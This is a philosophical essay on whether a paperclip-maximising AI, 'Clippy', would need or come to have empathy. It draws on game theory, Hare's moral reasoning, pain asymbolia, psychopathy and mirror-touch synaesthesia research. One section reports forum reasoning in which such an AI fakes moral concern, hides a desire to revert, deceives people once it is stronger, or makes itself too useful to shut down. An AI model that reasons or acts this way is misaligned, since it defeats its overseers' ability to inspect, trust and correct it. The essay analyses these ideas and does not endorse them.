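If half the population is constrained, $p$ has to be more than three times $q$. So if constrained maximisers recognise each other 90% of the time, straightforward ones must fool them less than 30% of the time. If only a tenth of the population is constrained, that limit drops to about 8%, so an agent surrounded by straightforward maximisers gains little by becoming constrained.

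Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argued that Gauthier's reasoning may apply only to one actor joining a population of rule-followers, who do not choose rationally. This would be a serious problem for a theory of morality among rational agents, but less of one for Clippy, which could be the only newcomer among humans who already have habits of trust.

*A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (2010) raises the further problem that Gauthier never specified how an agent would bind its future choices. A machine could do so by rewriting its own program. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a program that reads its opponent's code and cooperates only if the two programs are identical. Two copies need only compare their code to cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, and neither can gain by switching to a different program.

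On Gauthier's argument, then, Clippy has a reason to become reliable, and it could do so without caring about anyone. *Emotions as strategic signals*, by Don Ross and Paul Dumouchel, argues that Frank's theory has to be a version of Gauthier's. If so, guilt and sympathy are useful because they commit people to acting as they said they would, and an agent that can commit itself in some other way does not need them.

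Sympathy can work more directly, by changing what the players want. Suppose each player values the other's points at a fraction $w$ of its own. Against a cooperator, cooperating is then worth $2 + 2w$ and defecting is worth 3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth $3w$ and defecting is worth $1 + w$. In both cases, cooperating is better if $w$ is more than a half. Two players who care that much will each get 2 points instead of 1. Binmore points out that people who cared more about each other would no longer be playing the same game, though he does not deny that they would do better. He also expects natural selection to make animals value a full cousin's reproductive success at only an eighth of their own, far below the half needed here.

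### What Binmore and Harsanyi mean by empathy

Binmore thinks human societies could not work without empathy, though he doubts that sympathy explains much cooperation between strangers. In a 1994 book he wrote of "empathetic identification", in which someone sees a situation from another person's point of view while keeping track of whose preferences are whose. Someone who sympathises also wants the other person to fare well.

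Strategic reasoning requires this kind of identification, since each player's best choice depends on what the other will do. Binmore gives the example of Adam and Eve, who can hunt a stag together or hunt hares separately. If both hunt the stag, they get 4 points each. If only one waits for the stag, that player gets nothing and the hare hunter gets 3. If both hunt hares, they get 2 each.

Adam and Eve have always hunted hares, and Adam now promises to hunt the stag. Eve puts herself in his position. If he is telling the truth, his score rises from 0 to 4 when she hunts the stag too. If he is lying, her hunting the stag raises his score from 2 to 3. He would make the promise either way, so she learns nothing from it. Empathy, in Binmore's sense, has given Eve a reason not to take Adam at his word.

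Binmore also thinks comparing how well off different people are requires empathy. He builds on the economist John Harsanyi's work on what Binmore calls empathetic preferences. Whereas ordinary preferences rank outcomes for oneself, these rank being one person in one situation against being someone else in another, such as being Adam on a night shift against being Eve out of work.

According to Binmore, Harsanyi showed that under mild conditions such preferences amount to an exchange rate between one person's units of utility and another's. If an observer counts two of Eve's units as equal to one of Adam's, the observer would rather be Adam with 10 units than Eve with 16. Binmore thinks people use these rates, mostly without noticing, to decide what is fair in everyday matters like whose turn it is to wash the dishes. They pick up the rates by imitating people they admire.

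An agent could do all this without sharing anyone's feelings. Clippy could work out the going rate by watching how people divide things, much as it could learn the price of steel. Binmore's empathy is predictive understanding plus a scale for comparing people. What he calls sympathy is much closer to the empathetic understanding Pearce's side has in mind. So when Binmore writes that cooperation depends on empathy, he is not agreeing with Pearce.

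Other researchers use "empathy" in an even weaker sense. *Empathy Emerges Spontaneously in the Ultimatum Game* (Iranzo, Floría and colleagues, 2012) studies a game in which one player proposes how to share a pot and the other can veto the proposal, leaving both with nothing. It calls players empathic if they offer the least they would accept themselves. In its models, natural selection can favour such players when each one interacts with only part of the population and the roles change at random. Clippy would do badly by following this rule with people. It would accept a single paperclip, since that is better than none, so it would offer only one, and people would veto an offer that small.

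*Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons* offers more support for Pearce's side. It argues that nobody can fully identify with a person whose traits they could not acquire without becoming someone else, and it proposes basing comparisons of welfare on sympathy, which it defines as care and concern. If this is right, judging how well someone's life is going may require caring about them. But Clippy only needs to know what people will accept, which it can learn from their behaviour without knowing who is really better off.

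### Clippy rewriting itself

One participant in the 2013 thread accepted that Clippy might make itself more like a human. If people were strong enough to destroy Clippy and wise enough to see through it, an unchanged Clippy would make few paperclips before they stopped it. If it changed itself to value morality as well as paperclips, it could cooperate with them and make more. It might also give itself the ability to feel joy and pain, and tie both inseparably to paperclips.

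The participant added that Clippy would choose real moral concern only if no other strategy, such as lying successfully or making itself too useful to destroy, worked better. If Clippy were stronger than the humans, it could ignore their opinion of it, or use what it knew about them to deceive them.

Another participant imagined a Clippy that is hopeless with machinery and lives in a village where people make paperclips by hand. It serves as the village's therapist and life coach, and persuades people to make paperclips mainly by giving them good advice about their personal problems. It needs their goodwill because it has no other way to get paperclips. If someone gave it a paperclip machine that it could work, the villagers would have much less bargaining power.

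Arbital's *You can't get more paperclips that way* considers a Clippy that no longer depends on people. It argues that Clippy should not keep humans alive for the useful suggestions their varied experience could produce, because it would get more paperclips by storing the information from their brains and then simulating a much wider variety of agents. This argument is convincing if nobody can stop Clippy, but while people can still fight back or refuse to work, attacking them may well be the worse plan.

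Real concern also has disadvantages. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, imagines two people on a desert island, one of whom tries to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb. The victim's only defence is to become someone who ignores threats. In a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless the victim hands over a coconut. It was sensible to acquire the disposition, but acting on it now will kill them both. Gauthier once accepted that ignoring the threat would be rational, but later revised his view.

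Clippy would face a similar problem if concern for the supplier later stopped it from taking a much better opportunity. Real concern gains Clippy 70 paperclips in the original deal, since it gets 90 instead of 20. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that it will later be able to make 1,000 extra paperclips by harming her. If Clippy cared enough to pass that up, it would lose 100 paperclips on average, more than the 70 it gained, so it would do better not to change.

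Clippy might try to avoid this drawback by caring about the supplier only while she has power over it. The first participant suggested that Clippy could hide a desire to change back at a convenient moment. But then its concern would again be fake, in a different way, and whether Clippy gained would depend on how likely the supplier was to find the hidden desire. If she inspected its code thoroughly enough, Clippy would have to choose between lasting concern and worse terms.

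Pearce's side can fairly claim that good means-ends reasoning might sometimes lead a paperclip maximiser to become an agent that really cares about people, even though agents usually have reason to keep their goals as they are. But Clippy would make this change only if it expected more paperclips to result. Its partners would have to be able to verify its concern, have the power to refuse to cooperate, and be unwilling to settle for a guarantee of good behaviour. Clippy would not need to have discovered anything about suffering that changed its mind.

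M could still get deals that N could not, if people insisted on real concern and could recognise it. N would then fail at a task for lack of empathy, as GloriaSidorum's question requires. N would lack a useful trait, but its reasoning would not be at fault, just as an investor with less money can earn less than a richer one without being worse at investing. If N could rewrite itself, it could work out how useful empathy would be and become empathetic when the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. Otherwise, it would have to offer people better terms.

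## Whether knowing what suffering is like gives a motive to stop it

A Clippy that became empathetic to get better deals would do so because it had calculated that empathy would get it more paperclips. Pearce thinks no such calculation is necessary, because finding out what agony is like would itself make a paperclip maximiser want to stop it.

His reason, given in the comments collected on HedWeb, is that agony's being disturbing "is intrinsic to the experience itself". He doubted that it made sense to talk of understanding extreme distress while being indifferent to it. Paperclips seem valuable to his imaginary human fetishist only because of how someone has wired the man's brain. Pearce thought the badness of agony doesn't depend on anything else in this way. Panic, for example, is in his view bad for whoever is having it, whether fish, cow or human.

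Pearce also mentioned an argument by the philosopher G. E. Moore, who held that whatever natural qualities a thing has, people can still sensibly ask whether it is good. Pearce thought that a person in unbearable agony can't sensibly ask this about the agony.

Knowing what agony is like plausibly gives someone a motive to stop their own. But Clippy makes other people suffer, and someone who has been in agony could know exactly what it is like without minding that a stranger is in it now. The most developed argument that this knowledge also gives a motive to stop other people's suffering is in *Moral Thinking*, a 1981 book by the English philosopher R. M. Hare.

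### Hare's argument

Hare wanted to show that anyone who thinks about a moral question with all the facts and no mistakes in logic will reach the preference utilitarian answer, which is to do whatever best satisfies the preferences of everyone affected, giving stronger preferences more weight. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, examines the argument using the example of a lecturer whose two students, John and Mary, are waiting for him at his department. He would like to cycle there, but they would like him to drive because he would arrive sooner. His preference for cycling has a strength of 4, and John's and Mary's preferences against it have strengths of 3 and 2. (Hare largely took it for granted that people's preferences can be compared on one scale, which is very controversial.) Since $4 - 3 - 2 = -1$, a preference utilitarian would tell the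 lecturer to drive.

Hare thought that the lecturer could get to this answer by himself:

1. The lecturer asks whether he ought to cycle. For Hare, a moral judgement is a universal prescription, so it applies to every exactly similar situation, whoever is in which role. An online profile, *Richard M Hare*, gives the example of someone who says that it is wrong for me to break a promise to you, but not for you to break the same promise to me if our roles are reversed. That person's reasoning has gone wrong.
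2. He therefore imagines being John, with John's body, character and wishes as well as his place in the waiting room. He does the same for Mary.
3. He realises that if he were John, he would be against the cycling with a strength of 3. Knowing this, he now has a preference of strength 3 against the cycling in the imagined case where he is John, and likewise one of strength 2 for the case where he is Mary.
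4. All three preferences are now his own, so he weighs them as he would weigh any conflicting wishes, and drives.

Pearce's side would most like to establish that knowing what one would want leads to wanting it. The American philosopher Allan Gibbard named this the principle of Conditional Reflection: if I fully know what I would prefer in a hypothetical case, I must now have an equally strong preference about that case. Hare thought this followed from the meaning of "I", because calling an imagined person "I" partly means taking that person's side. If asked how he felt about being put in the place of someone who was being mistreated, with that person's preferences, he would say that he was already as averse to it as the victim was.

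Rabinowicz is not convinced by this principle. He knows that he would want to cause pain if he were a sadist, but this does not make him now want to cause pain in that case, because he judges the sadist's preference to be corrupt. He suggests that the principle needs qualifying, and that it may describe an ideally integrated person rather than follow from the concept of "I".

Clippy could treat every human preference the way Rabinowicz treats the sadist's. It knows that if it were a factory worker, it would want the shift to end. But ending the shift would mean fewer paperclips, so by its present standards it wants the shift to continue even in the imagined case where it is the worker. Yudkowsky reasoned the same way when he refused to let a heroin-addicted version of himself decide whether he should take heroin.

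Hare's principle is more convincing for pain than for sadism. Someone who learns that they will wake up during surgery tomorrow is horrified today, and it would be very strange for them to dismiss the agony as something only tomorrow's self would mind. But people care about what their own future will feel like. Clippy cares about its future only because it will be making paperclips then, so it may dismiss its own future agony in just this way.

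### From myself in John's place to John

The lecturer's preferences also concern three different situations: one where he is himself, one where he is John, and one where he is Mary. If he cycles to work this morning, he gets what he wants in the actual situation, and he doesn't go against his other two preferences, because he isn't John or Mary. He now cares about himself in John's place, but he still doesn't care about John. G. F. Schueler noticed this lack of conflict between the preferences in 1984, as did Ingmar Persson in 1989, and Rabinowicz calls it the No-Conflict Problem.

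Hare relied on the requirement that a moral judgement must apply to all the situations alike. The lecturer can test his preference for cycling, which has a strength of 4, by extending it to the case where he is John, whose opposing preference has a strength of 3. His own preference is stronger, so he would cycle. This method gives the utilitarian answer when only one other person is involved, but not when there are two. The lecturer compares his 4 with John's 3 and Mary's 2 separately, never with their total of 5. He would therefore cycle even though the students' combined preferences outweigh his.

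Persson suggested that the lecturer should pretend not to know which of the three people he is, and treat each possibility as equally likely. The lecturer would then expect $(4 - 3 - 2)/3 = -\tfrac{1}{3}$ from cycling, so he would drive. But Hare did not want moral reasoning to depend on make-believe, and Persson himself saw a problem, since a rational person is supposed to use all the relevant information, including who they are.

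Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg proposed that the lecturer should change his preferences as little as possible until he has the same preference, $x$, about all three situations. If he measures the size of the change as people measure distance in ordinary geometry, he has to minimise

$$(4-x)^2 + (-3-x)^2 + (-2-x)^2$$

The answer is the average of his three preferences, which is again $-\tfrac{1}{3}$. But this depends on how he measures the change. If he adds up the differences without squaring them, the answer is the middle value instead. Suppose the students hardly mind waiting, so the preferences are 4, −1 and −1. If he uses the average, $\tfrac{2}{3}$, he cycles, as a utilitarian would, but if he uses the middle value, −1, he drives. Squaring gives extra weight to large differences, which looks like a concern for fairness, and utilitarians do not care about fairness as such. Rabinowicz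 admits that he doesn't know why squaring should be what gives the utilitarian answer.

Daniel Elstein's solution is closer to what Hare had in mind. The lecturer applies each of his three preferences to all three situations straight away, treating each preference as one consideration among others. He then has a real conflict in every situation, and the total is always −1.

Elstein's version may well work as moral reasoning. But like the others, it works only if the lecturer is looking for a single prescription that covers everybody's position. He is looking for one only because he asked what he *ought* to do, and knowing how John feels did not make him ask. Hare accepted that someone who makes no moral judgements can be consistent, and he argued against living that way mainly on grounds of prudence. Clippy makes no such judgements, since it asks only which action leads to the most paperclips.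 According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, later generations are unlikely to accept that Hare's theory is logically valid anyway.

Zeno Vendler's view would make the moral question unnecessary. He thought that when the lecturer imagines being John, he is imagining the actual situation from John's point of view, rather than a different situation. If so, all three preferences are about the same morning, and they conflict after all. Rabinowicz thinks that this solves the No-Conflict Problem but creates another that may be worse. It makes Conditional Reflection much harder to believe, because the principle would now mean that just by knowing what John wants, the lecturer comes to want it equally strongly for the actual John. That is very close to what Pearce believes, but on Vendler's reading Hare's argument has to assume it, when it was supposed to be the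 conclusion.

### Learning that pain is bad

The philosopher Guy Kahane's *Feeling pain for the very first time* (2009), modelled on Jackson's story of Mary, considers an agent who feels pain for the first time. Kahane argues that the experience itself would give this agent normative knowledge, which is knowledge of what is good or bad, or of what there is reason to do. Mørch, in *Phenomenal Knowledge Why*, describes the agent as learning why pain is bad and why people should not inflict it on others.

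Kahane was arguing against internalism about practical reason, the view that what someone has reason to do depends on what they already want, or would want if they reasoned well. Suppose a woman who has never felt pain, and has no wishes about it, burns her hand. It seems to her that she has discovered a reason to keep away from stoves. An internalist can say that she has only acquired a new dislike, and that her reason began with it. But she would probably say that burning her hand would have been bad for her last week too, before she knew what pain was like.

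If Kahane is right, a Clippy that has never felt pain is missing some knowledge about value. It could presumably gain that knowledge, but one participant in the LessWrong thread thought this wouldn't change its behaviour. Clippy might well understand that causing suffering is wrong and still act as before, the participant argued, just as painting "suffering is wrong" on a thrown rock wouldn't make it swerve to avoid someone's head.

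Moral internalism would help Pearce here. It holds that sincerely judging an act to be right necessarily brings some motive or reason to do it. Kahane attacked a different view with a similar name. Pearce needs the badness of pain to be independent of what Clippy wants, so that Clippy can discover it, and he needs the discovery to change what Clippy wants. The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that facts that motivated everyone who knew about them would be strange, unlike anything else in the universe, and that this was a reason not to believe in them. Agony is a better candidate for such a fact than most, and Pearce could answer that it is exactly this kind of thing and that everyone has experienced it.

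Depression is a problem for moral internalism. In a 1979 paper, Michael Stocker argued that people who are exhausted or in despair may see that something would be good and have no desire to bring it about. A severely depressed father may know that his daughter is miserable, and know very well what misery is like, yet feel no motivation to get up and comfort her. Internalists usually reply that the judgement has to motivate only people who are thinking rationally, and that depression interferes with rational thought. But if Pearce relied on this reply, he would have to show that Clippy's indifference is irrational, and he could not do that by pointing out how bad agony feels.

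### Why people avoid pain

Mørch makes a different claim, about what people do rather than what they should do. In her version of the thought experiment, Mary has never felt pain. When Mary burns her hand, she learns what pain is like, and also that people try to avoid it because it feels like *this*. Physicists can explain one law by another, but they always end up with a law they can't explain further. Mary's explanation leaves no further question, because she can see why the feeling makes people avoid it by attending to the feeling again.

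Mørch also imagines Maya, who doesn't know how people react to pain. When Maya steps on a nail, she can predict from this one experience that she and everyone else will try to avoid the feeling unless they have a reason not to. Someone who had never felt pain would have to watch how people behaved, probably many times, before predicting the same thing.

This is the best argument for Pearce's claim that I know how to apply to one's own pain, though it depends on an assumption.

 

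Mørch assumes that pain has its effects because of how it feels, not because a law happens to link the feeling to the behaviour. Given that, she finds it inconceivable that pain, without any other motive, should make someone seek more of it or leave them indifferent. A sceptic might say that evolution made people expect pain to make them avoid it, much as infants seem to expect that objects won't affect each other at a distance. Mørch replies that people can imagine action at a distance if they try, but they can't imagine pain alone having either result.

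The reply is questionable because everyone who tries to imagine pain without avoidance has a human brain. Yudkowsky suggested that people can't see how their own feelings work. If he was right, they would find the link between pain and avoidance inevitable even if an engineer could build a mind without it.

Maya's shortcut could help a planner, but N can reach the same prediction by observation, and physicists predict very accurately from laws they can't explain further. Mørch's claim also allows other motives to outweigh the motive to avoid pain. People put up with pain to clean a wound, and in another of Mørch's examples Maya holds on to an electrified wire because she is curious about pain. Clippy might do the same to make paperclips. The claim also covers only a person's response to their own pain. Maya now knows why other people avoid nails, but she won't necessarily pick one up off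 the floor to spare them.

Even feeling pain may not be enough to make a creature act. Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, intelligent beings who observe the weather and think about it but never try to do anything. If such beings could be in pain, they would not try to avoid it. Mørch's simplest answer is to restrict her claim to subjects that can act. If Clippy contained a model of a suffering worker, and the model had no influence over Clippy's decisions, the model would be much like a Weather Watcher.

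### Pain that people do not mind

Brain damage occasionally leaves people with pain asymbolia, in which they say they feel pain but don't seem to mind it. In 1928, Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described a patient who smiled when they pricked her palm, said it hurt, and held the hand out further. People with the condition often ignore threats as well, such as someone swinging a hammer at them. Unlike people born unable to feel pain, they can tell that a pinprick hurts.

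The philosopher Nikola Grahek, in a 2007 book, interpreted asymbolia in a way that fits Pearce's view, although the condition looks like a direct counterexample to it. Grahek thought that ordinary pain combines a sensation with a feeling of unpleasantness, and that people with asymbolia have only the sensation. The unpleasantness also seems to occur without the normal sensation. In 1999, German researchers described a man who could no longer feel pain normally in one arm after a stroke. When they applied a painful laser to that hand, he reported a clearly unpleasant feeling somewhere between his fingertips and his shoulder, which he wanted to avoid, but he couldn't say what kind of sensation it was.

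Pearce's argument depends only on the unpleasantness of pain. He writes about agony, panic and despair, and he pointed out on HedWeb that damaged nerves can make people suffer intensely even when the pain gives them no information about their bodies. He explained masochism by saying that painful treatment in certain rituals releases the brain's own opioids, and that a masochist who took a drug to block them would stop enjoying the treatment. A participant called CCC objected that the needle at a blood donation clinic hurts without being at all disturbing. Pearce can accept that a pain sensation can be undisturbing, because his argument is about suffering.

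Kahane (2009), in *Pain, dislike and experience*, argues that pain may be bad because of how it feels, even if people only happen to dislike the sensation and a pain nobody dislikes is not bad in itself. Those two claims are widely held, and they seem to imply that pain is bad because people dislike it and not because of how it feels, as some philosophers conclude.

But Pearce has to define suffering carefully. If it means whatever people mind, then by definition nobody can suffer without minding, and we learn nothing about Clippy. Mørch avoids this problem by identifying unpleasantness from how it feels, and says there is no evidence that anyone feels it without trying to avoid it.

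In a 2015 paper, Colin Klein argued that patients with asymbolia feel normal pain but have lost the ability to care about their bodies, which he thinks is also why they ignore the hammer. If their pain is as unpleasant as anyone else's, somebody can experience pain in full and be unmoved by it, and Pearce is wrong even about people's own pain.

David Bain agrees with Klein that the patients no longer care about their bodies, but he thinks this changes what their pain is like. On his view, pain is unpleasant because it presents what is happening to one's body as bad, and it can't do that for someone who has stopped caring about their body. Bain's account seems the most plausible of the three. Grahek's has trouble explaining how the patients react to the hammer, which hasn't caused any pain yet, and Klein's has to explain how someone could smile through pain that was as unpleasant as ever.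 The evidence comes from few patients, so none of this is certain.

Bain's account lets Pearce keep the link between suffering and minding, but it requires caring to come before suffering. Clippy cares about its machinery only as a means to paperclips. If damage feels unpleasant only to someone who already cares about their body for its own sake, then Clippy couldn't start to care by learning how unpleasant damage feels. Despair and grief might work differently, since they aren't about the body.

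Pearce also gave some evidence against his own view. Yudkowsky had suggested that the desirability of happiness is just the way a mind represents its own motivation to do something. Pearce replied that happiness and motivation can occur separately. He had heard that injecting heroin brings bliss without desire, and he wrote that drugs acting on the brain's opioid and dopamine systems could produce bliss without motivation, or desire without pleasure. This is a reasonable objection to Yudkowsky. But if bliss need not make anyone pursue it, it is hard to see why agony must make anyone try to stop it. Pearce could say that agony disturbs even someone who has no motivation left, but then being disturbed would not be enough to give Clippy the motive that Pearce needs it to have.

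### The delights of paperclips

When Pearce wrote that anyone not disturbed by torture had not understood it, someone joked in reply that anyone who doesn't want to maximise paperclips hasn't understood the ineffable appeal of paperclipping. Yudkowsky makes the same point with his sentient paperclip maximiser. If people can understand a paperclip-lover's delight without wanting to make paperclips, the maximiser can presumably understand agony without wanting to stop it.

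Another participant asked whether humans who discovered an ultimate bliss that came only from creating paperclips should turn themselves into wire. Pearce answered that bliss has no special connection with paperclips, because it depends on brain activity that could also occur in someone who had never seen a paperclip. So a person who understood the paperclip-lover would learn that the *delight* was good, and could look for it elsewhere. I find no good reply to this as long as the example is about delight.

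The objection therefore depends on an experience that makes paperclips compelling without giving any pleasure. One participant suggested obsessive-compulsive disorder as a human analogy. Someone with the disorder may feel that the pencils on a desk have to be parallel, but get no enjoyment from straightening them. Pearce could reply that only the person's distress matters in this case, and that a treatment that removed it would do as much good as straightening the pencils.

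Pearce doubted that anything could matter to anyone without pleasure or pain. His best guess was that the natural world has a single measure of value, and that the feelings of humans and other animals reveal a small part of it. Yudkowsky thought Pearce was mistaking a quirk of his own mind for a feature of all minds. Pearce accepted that this was possible, but saw no reason to think he was so special that his own pains and pleasures revealed nothing about the rest of the world.

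The reply is circular. Pearce can exempt paperclip-lovers from his rule only if pleasure and pain are the only experiences that carry value, and his evidence for this comes from humans and other animals, which share an ancestry and much of their brain chemistry. Humans would find it just as hard to imagine any other kind of value if pleasure and pain had evolved only to guide their behaviour. Another participant pointed out that nobody knows how to tell whether an unfamiliar system has some other measure of value.

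Pearce also asked what it could mean for a mind without pleasure to find the thought of a paperclip rewarding. A participant answered that "rewarding" is a human word that doesn't really fit an agent that only ranks futures by how many paperclips they contain. Clippy could therefore agree with Pearce that paperclips don't matter to anyone, itself included, and keep making them.

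## What psychopathy and mirror-touch synaesthesia show

Some people seem to understand suffering without being moved by it. In the 2013 thread, a participant called shminux gave psychopaths as an example, writing that they know very well when someone is in pain or afraid but use this knowledge for their own purposes. Pearce replied that psychopaths have a profound cognitive deficit. Shminux answered that psychopaths might call it an advantage, since they keep all their intelligence without empathy getting in the way.

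Psychopaths are a harder case for Pearce than Clippy is. Pearce can say that Clippy doesn't know what pain is like because it has never been in pain, but a psychopath has had toothache and burned his fingers. If he knows what pain is like, knows that his victim is in pain, and keeps hurting them, then this knowledge doesn't by itself give anyone a motive to stop other people's suffering.

In his comments on HedWeb, Pearce accepted that a psychopath can know that his victims suffer, and can often predict people better than they can predict themselves. But he thought a psychopath could not represent someone else's experience as though it were literally his own. A psychopath who could do that would find that hurting other people was like hurting himself, and couldn't do it wantonly. In contrast, Pearce wrote that mirror-touch synaesthetes, who feel a touch on their own bodies when they see someone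 else touched, "can't run slaughterhouses or death camps".

Pearce's reply raises the standard for understanding. One now has to feel another person's pain as one's own, and it is not enough to have felt pain and to know that the other person is in pain. This makes it more plausible that understanding brings a motive, but harder to argue that a good planner needs such understanding. Pearce himself thought that hyper-empathetic people are rare because such accurate and impartial knowledge of other creatures' feelings would have put an organism at a disadvantage.

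### What psychopaths understand

Most researchers measure psychopathy with a checklist that the psychologist Robert Hare developed. An interviewer scores a person from 0 to 2 on each of 20 items, such as superficial charm, lack of empathy and poor control of behaviour. A total of 30 or more usually counts as psychopathy. *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men* (Radecki, Maurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 1% of adults score that high, but up to a quarter of prisoners do.

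The evidence on how well psychopaths read people is mixed. In an experiment with 155 male offenders, those with high psychopathy scores were better than the others at naming the emotions of people they had watched someone help or harm. In another experiment, people with higher scores made more mistakes about who would feel afraid, happy or sad. *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* (Shane and Groat, 2018) also cites several studies in which psychopathic people were worse at recognising negative emotions in faces and voices.

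Radecki and colleagues asked 804 men in American prisons how often they took other people's points of view and how much concern they felt for people in trouble. The 178 men with high psychopathy scores reported less of both than the 289 with low scores. The two measures overlap, however, and when the researchers controlled for that overlap, the groups differed only in concern. The average IQ was about 100 in the high group and 99 in the low group.

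These results fit shminux's description fairly well. But the men rated themselves, and someone can often consider other people's points of view and still get them wrong.

### Empathy on request

A 2013 brain-scanning study by Harma Meffert and colleagues, published in *Brain*, compared 18 psychopathic offenders with 26 other people. The University of Groningen's *People with psychopathy can empathize with others* (2013) describes the experiment's three parts. Participants first watched films in which one person touched another's hand in a loving, dismissive, painful or neutral way. The researchers then asked them to watch the films again and empathise with the people in them. Finally, a researcher touched the participants' hands in similar ways so that the team could find the brain regions that respond to experiencing such a touch.

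When participants watched the films without instructions, these regions responded less in the psychopathic group than in the control group. When the researchers asked everyone to empathise, the difference was much smaller. Meffert's team concluded that psychopathic people can share others' feelings but do so less automatically.

If they are right, people can raise or lower their empathy while looking at the same thing. The men could presumably tell a slap from a caress both times, so sharing a feeling does not seem to be part of recognising it. A person could then know that someone was in pain without feeling empathy, as shminux claimed.

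But the experiment did not measure how well the men understood the films when they weren't trying to empathise, so Pearce could say they understood less the first time. It also did not test whether they switch empathy on and off to suit themselves in ordinary life, which the university said needed more research.

It is also hard to tell from a brain scan what someone is feeling. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*, a review, calls the interpretation of Meffert's results somewhat speculative for this reason. Shane and Groat add that the men may have thought harder about the other person's pain without feeling any more themselves.

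Shane and Groat tested whether psychopathic people can increase their own emotions. They showed 72 pictures, most of them unpleasant, to 67 people on probation or parole. Before each picture, they told participants to watch it naturally or to try to strengthen or weaken whatever emotion it produced. The 15 people with the highest psychopathy scores had weaker brain responses when they just watched. When they tried to strengthen their emotions, activity rose in several regions involved in emotion, as it did in everyone else. Their ratings of how strongly they felt also matched their brain activity at least as well as other participants' did. But the study tested responses to unpleasant pictures in general, so it provides only indirect evidence about sharing another person's pain.

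Another study from 2013 supports Pearce. Jean Decety and colleagues showed 121 male prisoners pictures of painful injuries to hands and feet, and asked them to imagine the injury happening to themselves or to someone else. The most psychopathic men responded normally when they imagined their own pain, but not when they imagined someone else's. *Different patterns of connectivity between brain regions involved in empathic arousal* (2025), on the website Aftermath: Surviving Psychopathy, summarises the study. According to Neuroscience News, the researchers suggested that therapists could begin by having some psychopathic patients imagine their own pain.

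Pearce would expect this pattern, since the men responded to pain only when they imagined it as their own. The result also conflicts with Meffert's finding that asking people to empathise is largely enough to produce a response. The two teams used different pictures and instructions, and nobody has established which difference mattered. But Decety's result doesn't help Pearce show that knowledge motivates people. The men knew what the injury would be like for them, and presumably knew that it would hurt someone else too, yet they responded only to the thought of their own pain.

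Psychopaths' callousness may not come from a failure to share feelings automatically. In *Reply* (2014), Keysers, Meffert and Gazzola discuss evidence that autistic people's brains can also respond abnormally to other people's experiences without instructions, but fairly normally when the person is instructed. Autistic people are not generally callous, so if they can show the same pattern, something else must explain psychopaths' callousness.

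Psychopathic people may also take other people's points of view less automatically, according to work by Lindsey Drayton and colleagues that *Rational, emotional, or both?* discusses. In Drayton's 2018 experiment, prisoners looked at a cartoon figure in a room with dots on the walls and reported how many dots either they or the figure could see. Most people take longer to count the dots they see if the figure sees a different number, because they can't help noticing what it sees. The more psychopathic prisoners were slowed less by this, but they could still take the figure's point of view when asked. Clippy would presumably work like this, considering what people see and feel only when doing so helped it make paperclips.

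### People who feel what they see

About 1.6% of people have mirror-touch synaesthesia, according to an estimate in *Why vicarious experience is not an instance of synesthesia*. Mirrored pain seems to be much more common, with about 30% of people reporting it.

To check that the sensations were real, Banissy and Ward (*Mirror-touch synesthesia is linked with empathy*, 2007) touched ten synaesthetes on one cheek, both cheeks or neither while they watched someone else being touched. The synaesthetes had to report only the physical touches to their own faces. They were slower when the touch they saw produced a sensation on the cheek that had not been touched, and they sometimes reported that sensation as a physical touch, a mistake control participants made less often.

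Banissy and Ward also gave the synaesthetes and 45 other people a questionnaire about empathy. The average scores were:

| Scale | Mirror-touch synaesthetes | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactivity | 17.2 | 13.6 |
| Cognitive empathy | 19.3 | 15.5 |
| Social skills | 9.7 | 8.5 |
| Whole questionnaire | 51.3 | 46.2 |

Only the difference in emotional reactivity was statistically significant. The difference in cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what others think and feel, was slightly larger, but those scores varied more. Ten synaesthetes are too few to conclude that the condition affects one kind of empathy and not the other.

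Pearce cited Live Science's *Study*, a news report about this research. A synaesthete called Jane told the researchers that the condition "makes me more considerate about the feelings of others". Another, Alice, said she couldn't understand how people enjoy violent films, because she feels the injuries herself and can't look.

A larger study did not confirm the link with empathy. In *Mirror-Touch Synaesthesia Is Not Associated with Heightened Empathy*, Baron-Cohen, Robson and colleagues (2016) tested the largest group of mirror-touch synaesthetes studied until then. They reasoned that if these people had superior empathy, autism should be less common among them than in other people, because many autistic people find it hard to work out what others think and feel. They found no heightened empathy, and some of the synaesthetes were autistic.

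*Neural mechanisms of costly helping in the general population and mirror-pain synesthetes* (2024) tested with real money whether people who feel others' pain do more to reduce it. Participants watched someone receive painful stimulation and could give up some of their money to make it milder. As the pain became more intense, people who reported feeling others' pain increased their donations more steeply than other participants did.

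This is good evidence that feeling another person's pain can strengthen the motive to help, at least in people. But the participants who felt nothing on their own bodies also paid to help, so they must have had some other motive. Nobody has tested Pearce's claim that synaesthetes could not run a slaughterhouse, and small donations in a laboratory are weak evidence for it.

Someone who feels other people's pain may want only to stop feeling it, which Alice can do by looking away from the screen. In a 1981 experiment, the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues had students watch a woman called Elaine apparently receive electric shocks, then offered them the chance to take her place. Some students could leave after watching two of her ten trials, while others would have to watch them all. The researchers also led some students to believe that Elaine shared their values and interests, expecting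 this to increase their empathy for her.

Among students who thought Elaine was unlike them, 64% offered to take her place if they would otherwise have to keep watching, but only 18% did if they could leave. Among those who thought she was like them, 91% offered if they could leave and 82% if they couldn't. Most students in this second group were apparently concerned about Elaine herself, not just about their own distress at watching her.

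Pearce's argument requires Clippy to acquire this concern for the other person. If Clippy acquired only mirrored pain, it could end its own pain without relieving the workers' pain, by switching off its cameras in the factory or removing the connection that made it feel what it saw.

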